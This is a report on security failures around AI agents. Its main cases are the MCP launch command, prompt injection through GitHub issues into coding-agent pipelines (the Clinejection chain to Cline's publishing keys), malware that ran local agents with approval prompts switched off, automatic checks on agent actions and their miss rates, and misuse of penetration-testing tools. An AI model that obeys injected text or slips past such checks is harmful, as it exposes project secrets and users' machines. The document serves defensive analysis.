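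The figure of 7,374 comes from flyingpenguin, who describes all the servers as confirmed vulnerable. OX's announcement gives the figure as "7,000+ publicly accessible servers", which is a weaker claim because a server can be reachable and still block strangers from its MCP settings. The difference matters less for LangFlow, because any visitor could get a session token. The estimate of 200,000 is about 27 times the 7,374 count, and neither OX's announcement nor its technical write-up explains how the company got from one to the other. The estimate may also include machines on private networks, where only employees can reach the settings. The argument should not rely much on it.

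The download figure measures how popular the software is. According to flyingpenguin, the Python SDK had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM 57 million and FastMCP 22 million. These add up to 152 million, so they probably make up most or all of OX's total. Installing a package that depends on the SDK can also download the SDK, and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. More importantly, a program that uses the SDK to start one fixed tool is not exposed. OX's write-up compares the intended code with the bad practice, and the only difference is whether the developer or the user supplies the command.

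OX also tested a separate problem by submitting a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 online directories of MCP servers, nine of which accepted it. A user who installed such a server would have typed a normal launch command, so limiting who may fill in the command would not help.

### Anthropic's answer

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and asked for a change to the protocol or its SDKs. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". In the statement that flyingpenguin reproduces, the company said that starting a program is an explicit part of how local servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". It left developers to check users' input. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish.

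The function will run anything, so "secure default" is defensible only in a narrower sense. A tool started over STDIO opens no network port, so a malicious web page can't connect to it as web pages did to Ray on developers' laptops. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local tools for this reason. STDIO protects a running tool from outsiders, but it doesn't control who chooses the program to run.

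Other makers gave similar but not identical answers, though Flyingpenguin presents the replies from five organisations as the same. LangChain, whose framework passes commands on to the SDK, said the application's developer was responsible for checking input. FastMCP's developers referred OX to the MCP specification. Google called the behaviour in its Gemini command-line tool a "known issue" with no fix planned soon. Cursor, a code editor, replied that a user must accept each change to the settings file, which is at least a protection in software. Cantina reports that Cursor had earlier treated a closely related attack as a vulnerability. In that attack, an injected prompt got the agent to add an MCP entry, and Cursor fixed it by stopping the agent from writing such files without approval.

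After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security policy to advise that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution", according to flyingpenguin. In meeting notes of 31 March 2026, quoted by Cantina, the maintainers wrote that "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." By July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* went further than the earlier advice, stating that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges must enforce the separation themselves.

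The project also had an older rule that came closer to an enforced default. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed that any client offering one-click installation must first show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it, and this became part of the standard. The rule gives considerable protection to a laptop owner who clicks a stranger's link, although Delimarsky acknowledged that some users would approve a malicious command anyway. It doesn't protect a hosted service, because the visitor who types the command also approves it.

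*Security Best Practices* discusses a proxy, a separate program that launches tools on a client's behalf. It describes STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns that such a proxy can let an attacker use a flaw in a web page to take control of the whole machine. It recommends sandboxing the launched programs, restricting their access to files, and requiring extra authorisation for dangerous commands. A company running a hosted product could apply all of this advice, but it is only recommended ("SHOULD"). The scenario is also a proxy on the user's own computer, so an engineer building a website might not realise that the advice applies to their product.

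### The comparison with installing a package

*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) makes the best case for leaving MCP alone. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that OX's research is sound and that the products it tested had real bugs, but he objects to calling the launch command an architectural flaw. Developers' tools have run commands from settings files for years. Since about 2015, Jupyter, the notebook program that many data scientists use, has started whatever program its settings file names. Package managers run scripts when they install a package, and code editors can run tasks when someone opens a folder.

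Wiz's *Research Briefing* made the same comparison a year before OX's report, describing a local MCP server as an arbitrary program with "basically the same security model as package managers". If a user has decided to install a program, it makes little difference to their safety whether a package manager or an AI application starts it.

Hirschberg also compares the safeguards. Claude Desktop and Cursor ask for approval of each MCP server and need a restart, which he rates as medium protection. Docker, which runs software in isolated packages, will use any plug-in placed in a certain folder without asking. He ranks a tool called direnv highest because it ties the user's approval to the exact contents of a file and asks again after any edit. He suggests that MCP and the other tools could copy this. Such a check would have interrupted the Windsurf attack when the agent added the new entry.

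The comparison is right about personal computers, but a launch command that is no riskier than installing a package can still be quite risky. Hirschberg himself recounts that the Shai-Hulud worm used installation scripts to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025.

Hirschberg's argument is less useful for hosted products. His examples are files on a developer's own machine, and he notes that the tools' makers all assumed a person would review a file before a tool ran it. He uses Git, a program for managing versions of code, to explain where a vulnerability begins. Git is meant to run scripts from a particular folder, and a flaw exists only when a stranger's input crosses a trust boundary to get into that folder. By this standard, Letta and LangFlow were vulnerable and the SDK was not. This standard identifies which products contained the bug, but not whether the SDK's makers could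 have prevented it with less effort than everyone else.

### OX's four proposals

OX argued that they could, and asked for four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- Applications would start only tools defined beforehand in a manifest, a fixed file of approved entries, instead of accepting free text.
- The SDKs would block high-risk programs by default.
- A developer who let the command vary would have to set a flag acknowledging the danger.
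- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

The manifest fits hosted products best. A visitor picks "ledger" or "calendar" from a list, and the company's software looks up the command in the manifest. Cantina recommends the same design to companies that build on MCP. Customers can no longer add a tool the company hasn't approved, although they can still connect to one over the web. The manifest fits a laptop less well, because the owner has to be able to edit it, and an agent that can write the owner's files could edit it too.

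OX's own results are evidence against relying on the second proposal. Flowise already had a list of allowed programs, and OX presents that list's failure as proof that filtering in each product is inadequate. A list inside the SDK would fail for the same reason if it permitted programs that download and run other programs, and many MCP tools start through such programs. A small library called llmist has a default list of this kind, and a developer can trust another command with one explicit setting. llmist's *MCP Security* describes the list as necessary but not sufficient, because a permitted program can still install malicious code. The library at least shows that such a default is practical.

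The flag is the easiest change to make and, for hosted products, probably the most useful after the manifest, though it would not block anything permanently. BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports the researchers' argument that a mandatory flag makes the dangerous mode easy for auditors and automatic checkers to find. The flag would have helped most where nobody had thought about the danger. Letta's engineers apparently meant to offer only web connections, and they would have had to explicitly allow unsafe commands in their server before STDIO worked there. Flowise's engineers already knew of the danger and would have learned nothing from a flag.

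OX's account doesn't address the problem that the SDK receives the command as text, with nothing to show whether it came from the owner's settings file or a stranger's web form. A desktop application that reads its commands from a file would therefore need the flag too. If most legitimate programs have to set it, developers will copy it from example code without thinking, much as people click "allow always".

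### One fix or two hundred

OX argues for changing the SDKs because many more people would otherwise have to act. It counts more than 200 affected open-source projects and went through over 30 disclosure processes to get individual products repaired. Flyingpenguin counts ten official SDKs, one for each supported programming language. If people who understand the launch function changed those ten SDKs, they would replace hundreds of separate repairs by people who may not know the function is dangerous. Even a team that knows can get the repair wrong, as Flowise's did.

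OX overstates this when it promises that a change would "instantly" protect everyone downstream. A product gets the protection only when its developers install the new version. Some would respond to the broken connection by switching the protection off, though they would at least have been told what it is for. The dispute resembles the one over Ray's missing login. Ray's maker also classed a dangerous capability as intended, and later added a protection anyway.

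The defenders' strongest point is that no SDK can decide who is entitled to run programs on somebody else's server. The company that shows visitors the command field has to decide that, and it remains at fault if it lets anyone fill it in. That doesn't mean the SDK should make the unsafe version as easy to write as the safe one. A separate function for commands that come from users, with a name that describes the danger, would warn website developers without breaking desktop software. The law may assign responsibility for such a mistake differently than engineers would.

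Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes in the protocol's next version, dated 28 July, and none of them restricts the launch command. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the new specification's page on local mode, still has the client launch the server as a subprocess, without limiting which program that may be. The version's security changes mainly concern logins for remote servers. For example, clients must now keep credentials issued by one authorisation service from being used with another.

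Compatibility can't fully explain the omission. In the same release, the maintainers removed the opening handshake between client and server so that MCP could run more easily across large groups of machines, even though this forced many developers to rewrite code. They also adopted a rule that features stay available for at least twelve months after the project marks them for removal, so marking free-form launch commands for removal would give developers of existing products at least a year to adapt.

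### The SQLite reference server

A fix to a shared component reaches only the products that still get the component from its maker. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro described a flaw in a small MCP server that Anthropic had published to demonstrate the protocol. The server let a model query SQLite, a widely used database program, but its code inserted text from outside directly into database commands. Programmers have known for decades how to avoid this weakness, which David C contrasts with prompt injection.

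Trend Micro's example was a customer support agent. An attacker could send a support ticket whose text changed the database command and planted an instruction among the stored records. When the agent later read that record, it might trust the instruction and use its access to email or customer data to carry it out.

By then people had copied the code on GitHub more than 5,000 times. GitHub counts copies of a whole repository, and this one held many other demonstration servers, so the figure doesn't measure how many products used the SQLite code. Anthropic had archived the server in May 2025 and did not plan to repair it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the reference servers, which is separate from the SDK policy, describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and does not accept vulnerability reports about them.

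The label fairly describes what the code was for. But developers learn a new protocol largely by copying its official examples, and a file pasted into a product doesn't include the repository's warning. A late repair would have protected only those who copied the code afterwards. Anthropic could have protected everyone who copied it by having the original version pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, which takes about the same amount of code.

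## Coding agents moved from a developer's terminal to automated pipelines

Like MCP's launch command, the first coding agents were designed for a person working on her own computer. A developer started the agent, told it what to do and approved its commands. Software projects then put the same agents into automated pipelines, where a stranger can start one by filing a bug report and nobody approves its commands.

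### At the terminal

Anthropic's Claude Code was originally designed to work under a developer's supervision. It can read the project's files without asking, but it shows the developer each command and waits for approval before running it. It can write only in the folder where the developer started it, unless she explicitly allows more.

In a terminal, the developer writes the instructions and reviews each command before it runs, and the agent runs with her access. If a file she downloaded contains a prompt injection, the agent may propose a harmful command, but she can refuse it.

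### What changes in a pipeline

GitHub, which hosts code for many projects, can run programs automatically when somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). The project lists the steps in a file called a workflow. GitHub carries them out on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, which may receive keys for cloud services, AI models and package publishing (Microsoft, 2026). Maintainers can use ready-made components called actions to add an agent to a workflow with a few lines of text. The agent might label new issues, look for duplicates or review proposed changes.

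| | Developer's terminal | Pipeline open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the agent | The developer | Anyone who opens an issue or pull request |
| Who writes its instructions | The developer | A maintainer, often with the outsider's text pasted in |
| Who approves commands | The developer, one at a time | Nobody, though a maintainer has chosen the tools in advance |
| Whose access it has | The developer's | The project's, sometimes including publishing keys |

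In a pipeline, the most valuable things to protect are the keys that the project gives to the temporary virtual machine running the agent. The machine resembles the isolated environment that makers recommend for running agents without approval, but that isolation protects the machine, not the keys. Deleting the machine afterwards doesn't help if a stranger has already copied a key.

*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in live pipelines, attributes the danger to a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which a workflow may do at most two of three things: read outsiders' text, access secrets, and either change things or communicate externally. The rule is hard to follow strictly. An agent that labels strangers' issues must read their text and change labels, so it should hold no secrets, but it usually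 needs at least the API key for its model.

### Aikido's warning and a larger count

In December 2025 the security company Aikido reported that many projects had built pipelines of this kind. Daelman wrote in *PromptPwnd* that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, and described in detail a case at Google, which had an agent sorting issues in the public repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Aikido's researchers worked on a private copy of the repository with test keys. They filed an issue containing hidden instructions, and the agent published the keys in that issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

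Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, did not name the five companies or say how many it had examined, so its figures don't show how common the problem was. Some of the workflows ran only for people with special permissions, while others ran for anyone. CyberScoop reported that Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with other companies on fixes.

In a later study, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI components and judged 496 (3.7%) exploitable by an outsider. These belonged to 440 repositories, including the one for OpenAI's Codex agent. The researchers identified them by tracing data through the workflow files and reviewing each result by hand, not by attacking the projects. In 393 cases the component was GitHub's AI Inference, which mostly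 just returns a model's answer. The danger usually came from a later step that used the answer in a command.

### How an issue could reach Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their code editors. On 21 December 2025, a few weeks after Aikido's report, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude Code Action to answer and sort new issues. The workflow's settings let any GitHub user trigger the agent and gave it tools for running commands, writing files and fetching web pages.

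The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the problem later that month. Writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, he described how a single issue could lead to control of Cline's releases:

1. A stranger opens an issue with an instruction in its title.
2. The workflow pastes the title into the agent's prompt, and the agent runs the stranger's code.
3. The code replaces files in a cache, a store that the project's workflows share to save time.
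4. The workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads those files and runs them.
5. The stranger's code copies the publishing keys.

Cline's maintainers had restricted the issue-sorting workflow's access to GitHub, and the only secret it exposed directly was the key for Anthropic's models. Someone reviewing only that file could have underestimated the risk, because the cache connected this workflow to one with much more authority, and the keys for publishing the nightly version could also publish the main one. Khan tried the first part of the attack on a copy of the repository, using his own model key, and the agent ran his code every time.

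Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. After three more attempts to reach Cline brought no substantive reply, he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent workflows the same day, stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache, and began replacing its keys. Khan then forwarded a message from an anonymous person who claimed to have keys that still worked. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old keys.

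### The unauthorised release

Cline had deleted the wrong key. On 17 February someone used the remaining key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The intruder had added a script that also installed OpenClaw, which nobody installing Cline had asked for. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but by default it runs commands without approval.

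The release stayed up for about eight hours, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which rates the incident as low severity. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, a figure that AgentWiki credits to the security company Snyk. Cline's editor extensions, which account for most of its users, were unaffected. The company had recently celebrated five million installations, so a malicious extension could have reached far more people.

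The intruder probably got the key through the issue-sorting agent, but this is unproven. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Khan says only that this "presumably" happened. He had noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly publishing workflow between 31 January and 3 February, with traces resembling those of a cache-attack tool he had released. The traces suggest that someone had tampered with the cache before he published his findings, but they don't show how that person got in.

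Cline acknowledged that its response to the first report had been unacceptable and that it should have checked the keys more carefully after Khan's warning. Cline now publishes to npm through a system in which GitHub authenticates each release, so it no longer needs a stored key.

### Anthropic's default and Anthropic's example

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs only for people with write access (permission to change the project's code), but Cline turned this safeguard off. The action's documentation labelled the setting that admits everyone else "RISKY" and reserved it for workflows with extremely limited permissions. Cline's maintainers had limited the workflow's GitHub access, but they had also let the agent use a command line.

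However, Anthropic's official example of an issue-sorting workflow also turned the default off. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found the setting in that example and in one of Anthropic's own workflows. The example included a comment that the setting was required if people without write access file issues. Many projects had copied it from the example, though neither RyotaK nor Khan establishes whether Cline was one of them. As with the SQLite server, developers could copy the code without reading the warning on another page.

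The comment in the example was accurate. An agent that ignores strangers can't sort their issues, so a project that wanted this feature had to remove the protection. People will often switch off a default that blocks a common use, and it helps if a second protection then takes over. Anthropic has since added one. When a workflow admits people without write access, the action automatically runs shell commands in a sandbox and hides the project's secrets from them.

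Microsoft found a gap in this protection in April 2026. The agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still read the secrets. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May, six days after Microsoft's report.

The original default was also unsafe because it let every automated GitHub account through without checking its permissions, so an outsider could create one and use it to trigger the agent. Anthropic fixed this in January, four days after RyotaK reported it. It later stopped publishing a summary of each run by default and made the agent ignore issues edited after the run starts. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting strangers trigger the agent.

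Cline is mostly responsible for its own incident. It removed the protection, gave the agent powerful tools, left a private report unanswered for 39 days, and then revoked the wrong key. Anthropic is partly responsible for the wider pattern, because its example showed people how to remove the protection but didn't make the consequences clear.

### Limits on who can start an agent

Data from Wang and colleagues suggest that a default limit on who may trigger an agent makes workflows much less likely to be exploitable. Each share below is the number of exploitable workflows using a component divided by the number of all workflows the researchers found using it.

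| Component | Built-in limit on who triggers it | Workflows | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI action (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| AI Inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two Claude components are the best comparison because both run Anthropic's agent. The share of exploitable workflows was about 35 times higher for the component without a limit. Some of that difference may come from people choosing the two components for different jobs. The analysis also counted a workflow as safe if it had a suitable limit, without attacking the limit itself, so a flaw like the one RyotaK found wouldn't appear in these figures.

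Few deployers added protection of their own. Wang and colleagues identified 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach an agent or a sensitive command without a safeguard. The AI component's own limit blocked the text in 335 of these workflows, and a check written by the project blocked it in 56, including 29 that had both protections. Yet only 21 of the 1,033 AI components they examined offered any control over who could trigger them.

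Actual attacks seem to be rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the maintainers' own agents for sorting, reviewing or testing. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project first.

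Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing hidden comments before the model read the text stopped all the attacks. That filter is easy to add and worth having, but it would not have protected Cline, because the attack Khan described used an issue's visible title. The count of 43 also leaves out visible attacks, so the true number is higher.

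### Switching off the prompts

Developers can also remove the human check at their own terminals. Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions option does this, and Google's and Amazon's coding agents have equivalents. Anthropic tells users to use its option only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where the agent can't cause damage. Administrators can disable the option for a whole organisation.

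According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The company advises doing this only in an isolated environment, but doesn't report how many of these sessions run in one. Almost half of command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Most of those rules cover programs such as Python, which can run any code, so in practice they approve nearly everything.

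Even with permission prompts turned off, a separate prompt appears before dangerous deletions and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes, according to a changelog in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*.

### The Nx packages

On 26 August 2025, intruders published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software with about six million installations a week. They had stolen the project's npm key through a workflow that treated the title of a pull request as part of a command, an old kind of flaw that involves no AI. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the account from the company behind Nx, the repository also still had a GitHub setting that gave every workflow write access. GitHub had made read-only access the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. New defaults in Redis and MongoDB had likewise left older installations unprotected.

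The packages were available for four hours. Their installation script searched each victim's computer for passwords and keys. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with approval prompts switched off, and asked the agent to list files that might contain secrets.

This part of the attack worked badly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which examined a large sample of the stolen data, reports that about half the victims had one of the three agents installed. Claude refused nearly a quarter of the requests, and a default limit to the project folder stopped nearly a quarter of the runs with Gemini. Some runs failed because Claude Code requires the user to accept its no-prompt mode before the mode will work. Overall, the agents helped steal files in under a quarter of cases, and those files contained fewer than 100 working secrets. The first phase of the attack exposed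 more than 2,000 secrets from over 1,700 users, mostly through ordinary code.

The intruders' script already ran with the victim's rights and could have searched the same files itself, so the option to skip prompts gave them no extra access. But skipping the prompts removed a chance for the victim to notice something odd. A tool's maker can't stop malware on a user's computer from using an option, but Gemini's folder limit stayed in force with the prompts off and still prevented some thefts.

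Nx no longer uses a stored npm key. A person must now approve each release with a second login step, and outside contributors need approval to start its pipelines.

### Do prompts train people to approve everything?

Many developers switch off approval prompts because there are too many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear, with some reports fitting both descriptions. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the problem is older than agents, since few phone users read or understood the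 permission screens that appeared when they installed an app.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence that they approve without reading, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they read some requests. But people may reject a plan only because they prefer another way of writing the program.

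Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the claim that repetition wears people down.

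The study gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate model that can block an agent's actions. It blocked 937 (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The numbers in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals. Of the 116 commands the check allowed, the testers refused only 6. Asking a tired person to approve those commands as well would therefore have added very little.

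The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was deciding whether to replace the prompts when it ran the study. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on agents that exceed their instructions. Participants who relied on prompts approved 96 of 238 such actions, so they stopped about 60%. Each participant saw seven of these actions, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw only one, often after dozens of harmless prompts. In the initial sample of 94, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts did. Prompts can therefore work if there are few enough for people to read.

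### Automatic checks

Anthropic introduced its automatic check, called auto mode, in March 2026. It became the default on individual and team plans in August, and by late September, according to Morph's changelog, on every plan where nobody has chosen another mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. A filter scans the files, web pages and other results the agent receives, and warns the agent about likely prompt injections.
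2. Claude Code allows low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing those in the project, without further checks.
3. For anything else, a second model looks at the user's messages and the agent's actions, and decides whether the user authorised this one.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

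The second model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get something approved. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which keeps most injected text away from it.

In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of a small sample of 52 cases from real work in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. When the outside firm Apollo Research tested the check with synthetic attacks, it missed 12%, which fell to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

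Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps. A similar check in OpenAI's Codex cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. The test is a poor basis for ranking the two companies because Anthropic commissioned it and the attacks were developed against an older Claude model.

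Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may use the two modes for different work, which could explain part of the gap. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At launch, Anthropic also advised users to run auto mode in an isolated environment, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

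Isolation remains optional for most people who run agents at a terminal. Anthropic offers a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, but the user has to turn it on. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new tool may need its own permissions. Anthropic considers isolation most important for agents that run with few prompts or unattended, which includes nearly every agent in a pipeline.

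An automatic check is harder to get right in a pipeline, because it relies on the user's messages to decide what the user wants. Cline's workflow pasted the title of a stranger's issue into the agent's instructions, so a check could have mistaken the stranger's words for the maintainers' consent. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. The text would then be treated as something the agent has read. Anthropic's filter scans such text, and Anthropic's second model does not receive it. If the check keeps blocking actions in an unattended run, Claude Code stops the run because there is no user to ask.

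## Security testing tools used without permission

People who misuse security testing tools are usually entitled to use them, and lack only permission from the owners of the computers they attack. This differs from the Cline case, where an outsider could steer someone else's agent.

### What makes a penetration test legal

A penetration test is an attack that the target's owner has ordered. Suppose a firm hires two testers to find out whether a thief could reach its payroll. Before they start, both sides sign a document that names the client and lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. It also sets the dates and permitted methods, and gives a phone number to call if something breaks. The testers then try to get in as a criminal would, and report what they find. Without the owner's consent, the same work would be a crime in most countries, for example under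 the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

Security testing tools are designed on the assumption that a system's owner has agreed to the test. Without that agreement, they can be used to break into a system against its owner's will. The software usually can't check for permission, because it receives an address and a command that look the same with or without it. Testing tools are dual-use, meaning that their functions serve defenders and attackers equally. Makers can't easily avoid this, because a client would learn little from a test that used weaker methods than a criminal would.

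Even people can struggle to tell whether permission for a security test is valid. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the company Coalfire at the county courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired them to test the building's security, and they were carrying the paperwork. But the county owned the courthouse, and its officials disputed the state's right to authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

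### Cobalt Strike

Makers of security testing tools had this problem long before AI agents. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product now owned by the US company Fortra, imitates an intruder who has already got into a network. Testers use it to control machines remotely, move between them and gain higher privileges in what SC Media calls "a trusted, controlled environment". Fortra vets its customers before selling to them.

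Vetting buyers doesn't stop other people from copying the program. Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded pirated versions from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, and that the training guides and videos made for paying customers let criminals use the program with little skill or money. Investigators have found it in attacks by the Ryuk and Conti ransomware gangs. Extortionists used a pirated copy to attack Ireland's health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its computer system, according to Microsoft.

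In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about attacks, obtained a US court order against the pirated copies. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* explains that the order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which help take criminals' servers offline. Microsoft had previously used such orders against the servers controlling particular malicious programs. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the new action as broader and more complex because it aimed to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product wherever they were.

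Police joined the effort against unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security testing tool, in the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency coordinated an operation against 690 instances at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80%.

### What the takedown figures measure

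The 593 addresses are 86% of those the police targeted, but the police could target only the servers they had found. Intruders used these servers to control other computers, so losing one cuts an intruder off from his current victims, at least for a time. He still has his copy of Cobalt Strike and can rent another server.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild fell by 80% over two years. Some headlines, such as ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*, presented this as a fall in misuse, but the numbers of copies and attacks can change at different rates, because one gang can attack a hundred companies with one copy. Criminals who know that Fortra is looking for their servers also have a reason to hide them better, and hidden servers would drop out of the count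 while still in use.

Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that "dwell time" in the United States fell to less than a week. In security, the term normally means how long an intruder stays inside a victim's network. Here it probably means how long a criminal server stays online after someone identifies it, because Fortra credits the fall to faster takedown notices to hosting companies.

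These numbers don't measure how many criminals gave up and how many switched to other tools. Microsoft researchers had reported in August 2022 that some intruders were adopting Sliver, an open-source alternative to Cobalt Strike. The campaign probably made pirated Cobalt Strike less convenient, which has some value because the gangs had chosen it for its convenience.

### HexStrike AI

A Cobalt Strike user decides each step, but an agent's user can give it a goal instead of a series of commands. Three agent-driven testing tools drew warnings between September 2025 and March 2026, but the evidence that criminals had used them was much stronger for some than for others.

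The security researcher Muhammad Osama published HexStrike AI as an open-source tool for authorised testing and bug hunting. It connects a language model to more than 150 existing security programs. In early September 2025, the security company Check Point warned that criminals were taking an interest in it. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) bases this on "dark web chatter" about using the tool against three flaws that Citrix had disclosed the week before in NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some posters claimed to have exploited the flaws and offered what seemed to be vulnerable machines to other criminals.

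This is good evidence that criminals were interested in the tool, but weak evidence that they used it. People who sell access on a crime forum benefit from sounding capable, and a vulnerable machine offered for sale doesn't show which tool found it. Citrix had also said, when it disclosed the flaws, that intruders were already exploiting one of them. Check Point hedged in places, writing that the tool "has been claimed" to be quickly repurposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* dropped that caution and stated that criminals were already abusing it.

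### Villager

Villager came from Cyberspike, a name registered to a Chinese company, Changchun Anshanyuan Technology. Villager's stated purpose was also to automate authorised testing. A developer uploaded it to PyPI, the standard public source of Python packages, on 23 July 2025. In *Cyberspike Villager*, written for the security company Straiker, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) counted 10,030 downloads by 11 September. The Hacker News (2025) soon put the total at nearly 11,000.

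As with the MCP packages, download counts don't show how many people used Villager. The first total averages about 200 downloads a day, but Regalado and Rousseau saw just over 200 every three days during their investigation. Most of the downloads may therefore have come in a burst soon after release, when automatic copying is likely to be heaviest.

Regalado and Rousseau conclude that attackers had already deployed Villager because they found it "in active use on VirusTotal", a website where anyone can upload a file for dozens of antivirus programs to scan. An upload shows only that somebody had a copy, and that person could be a criminal, a worried administrator or another researcher. They name no victim, and their evidence supports only their weaker claim elsewhere that criminal use is a "realistic risk".

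Regalado and Rousseau have better evidence against the maker, Cyberspike. One of its earlier products contained components identical to those of AsyncRAT, a remote-control program popular with criminals. It could also hijack webcams and Discord accounts, which few clients would want in a security test. Villager destroys its working environment and logs after 24 hours, which the two researchers see as a way to avoid investigators. Temporary environments are common in ordinary software, but a paid tester needs a record of the work, so automatic deletion of the logs suits an intruder better.

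### CyberStrikeAI

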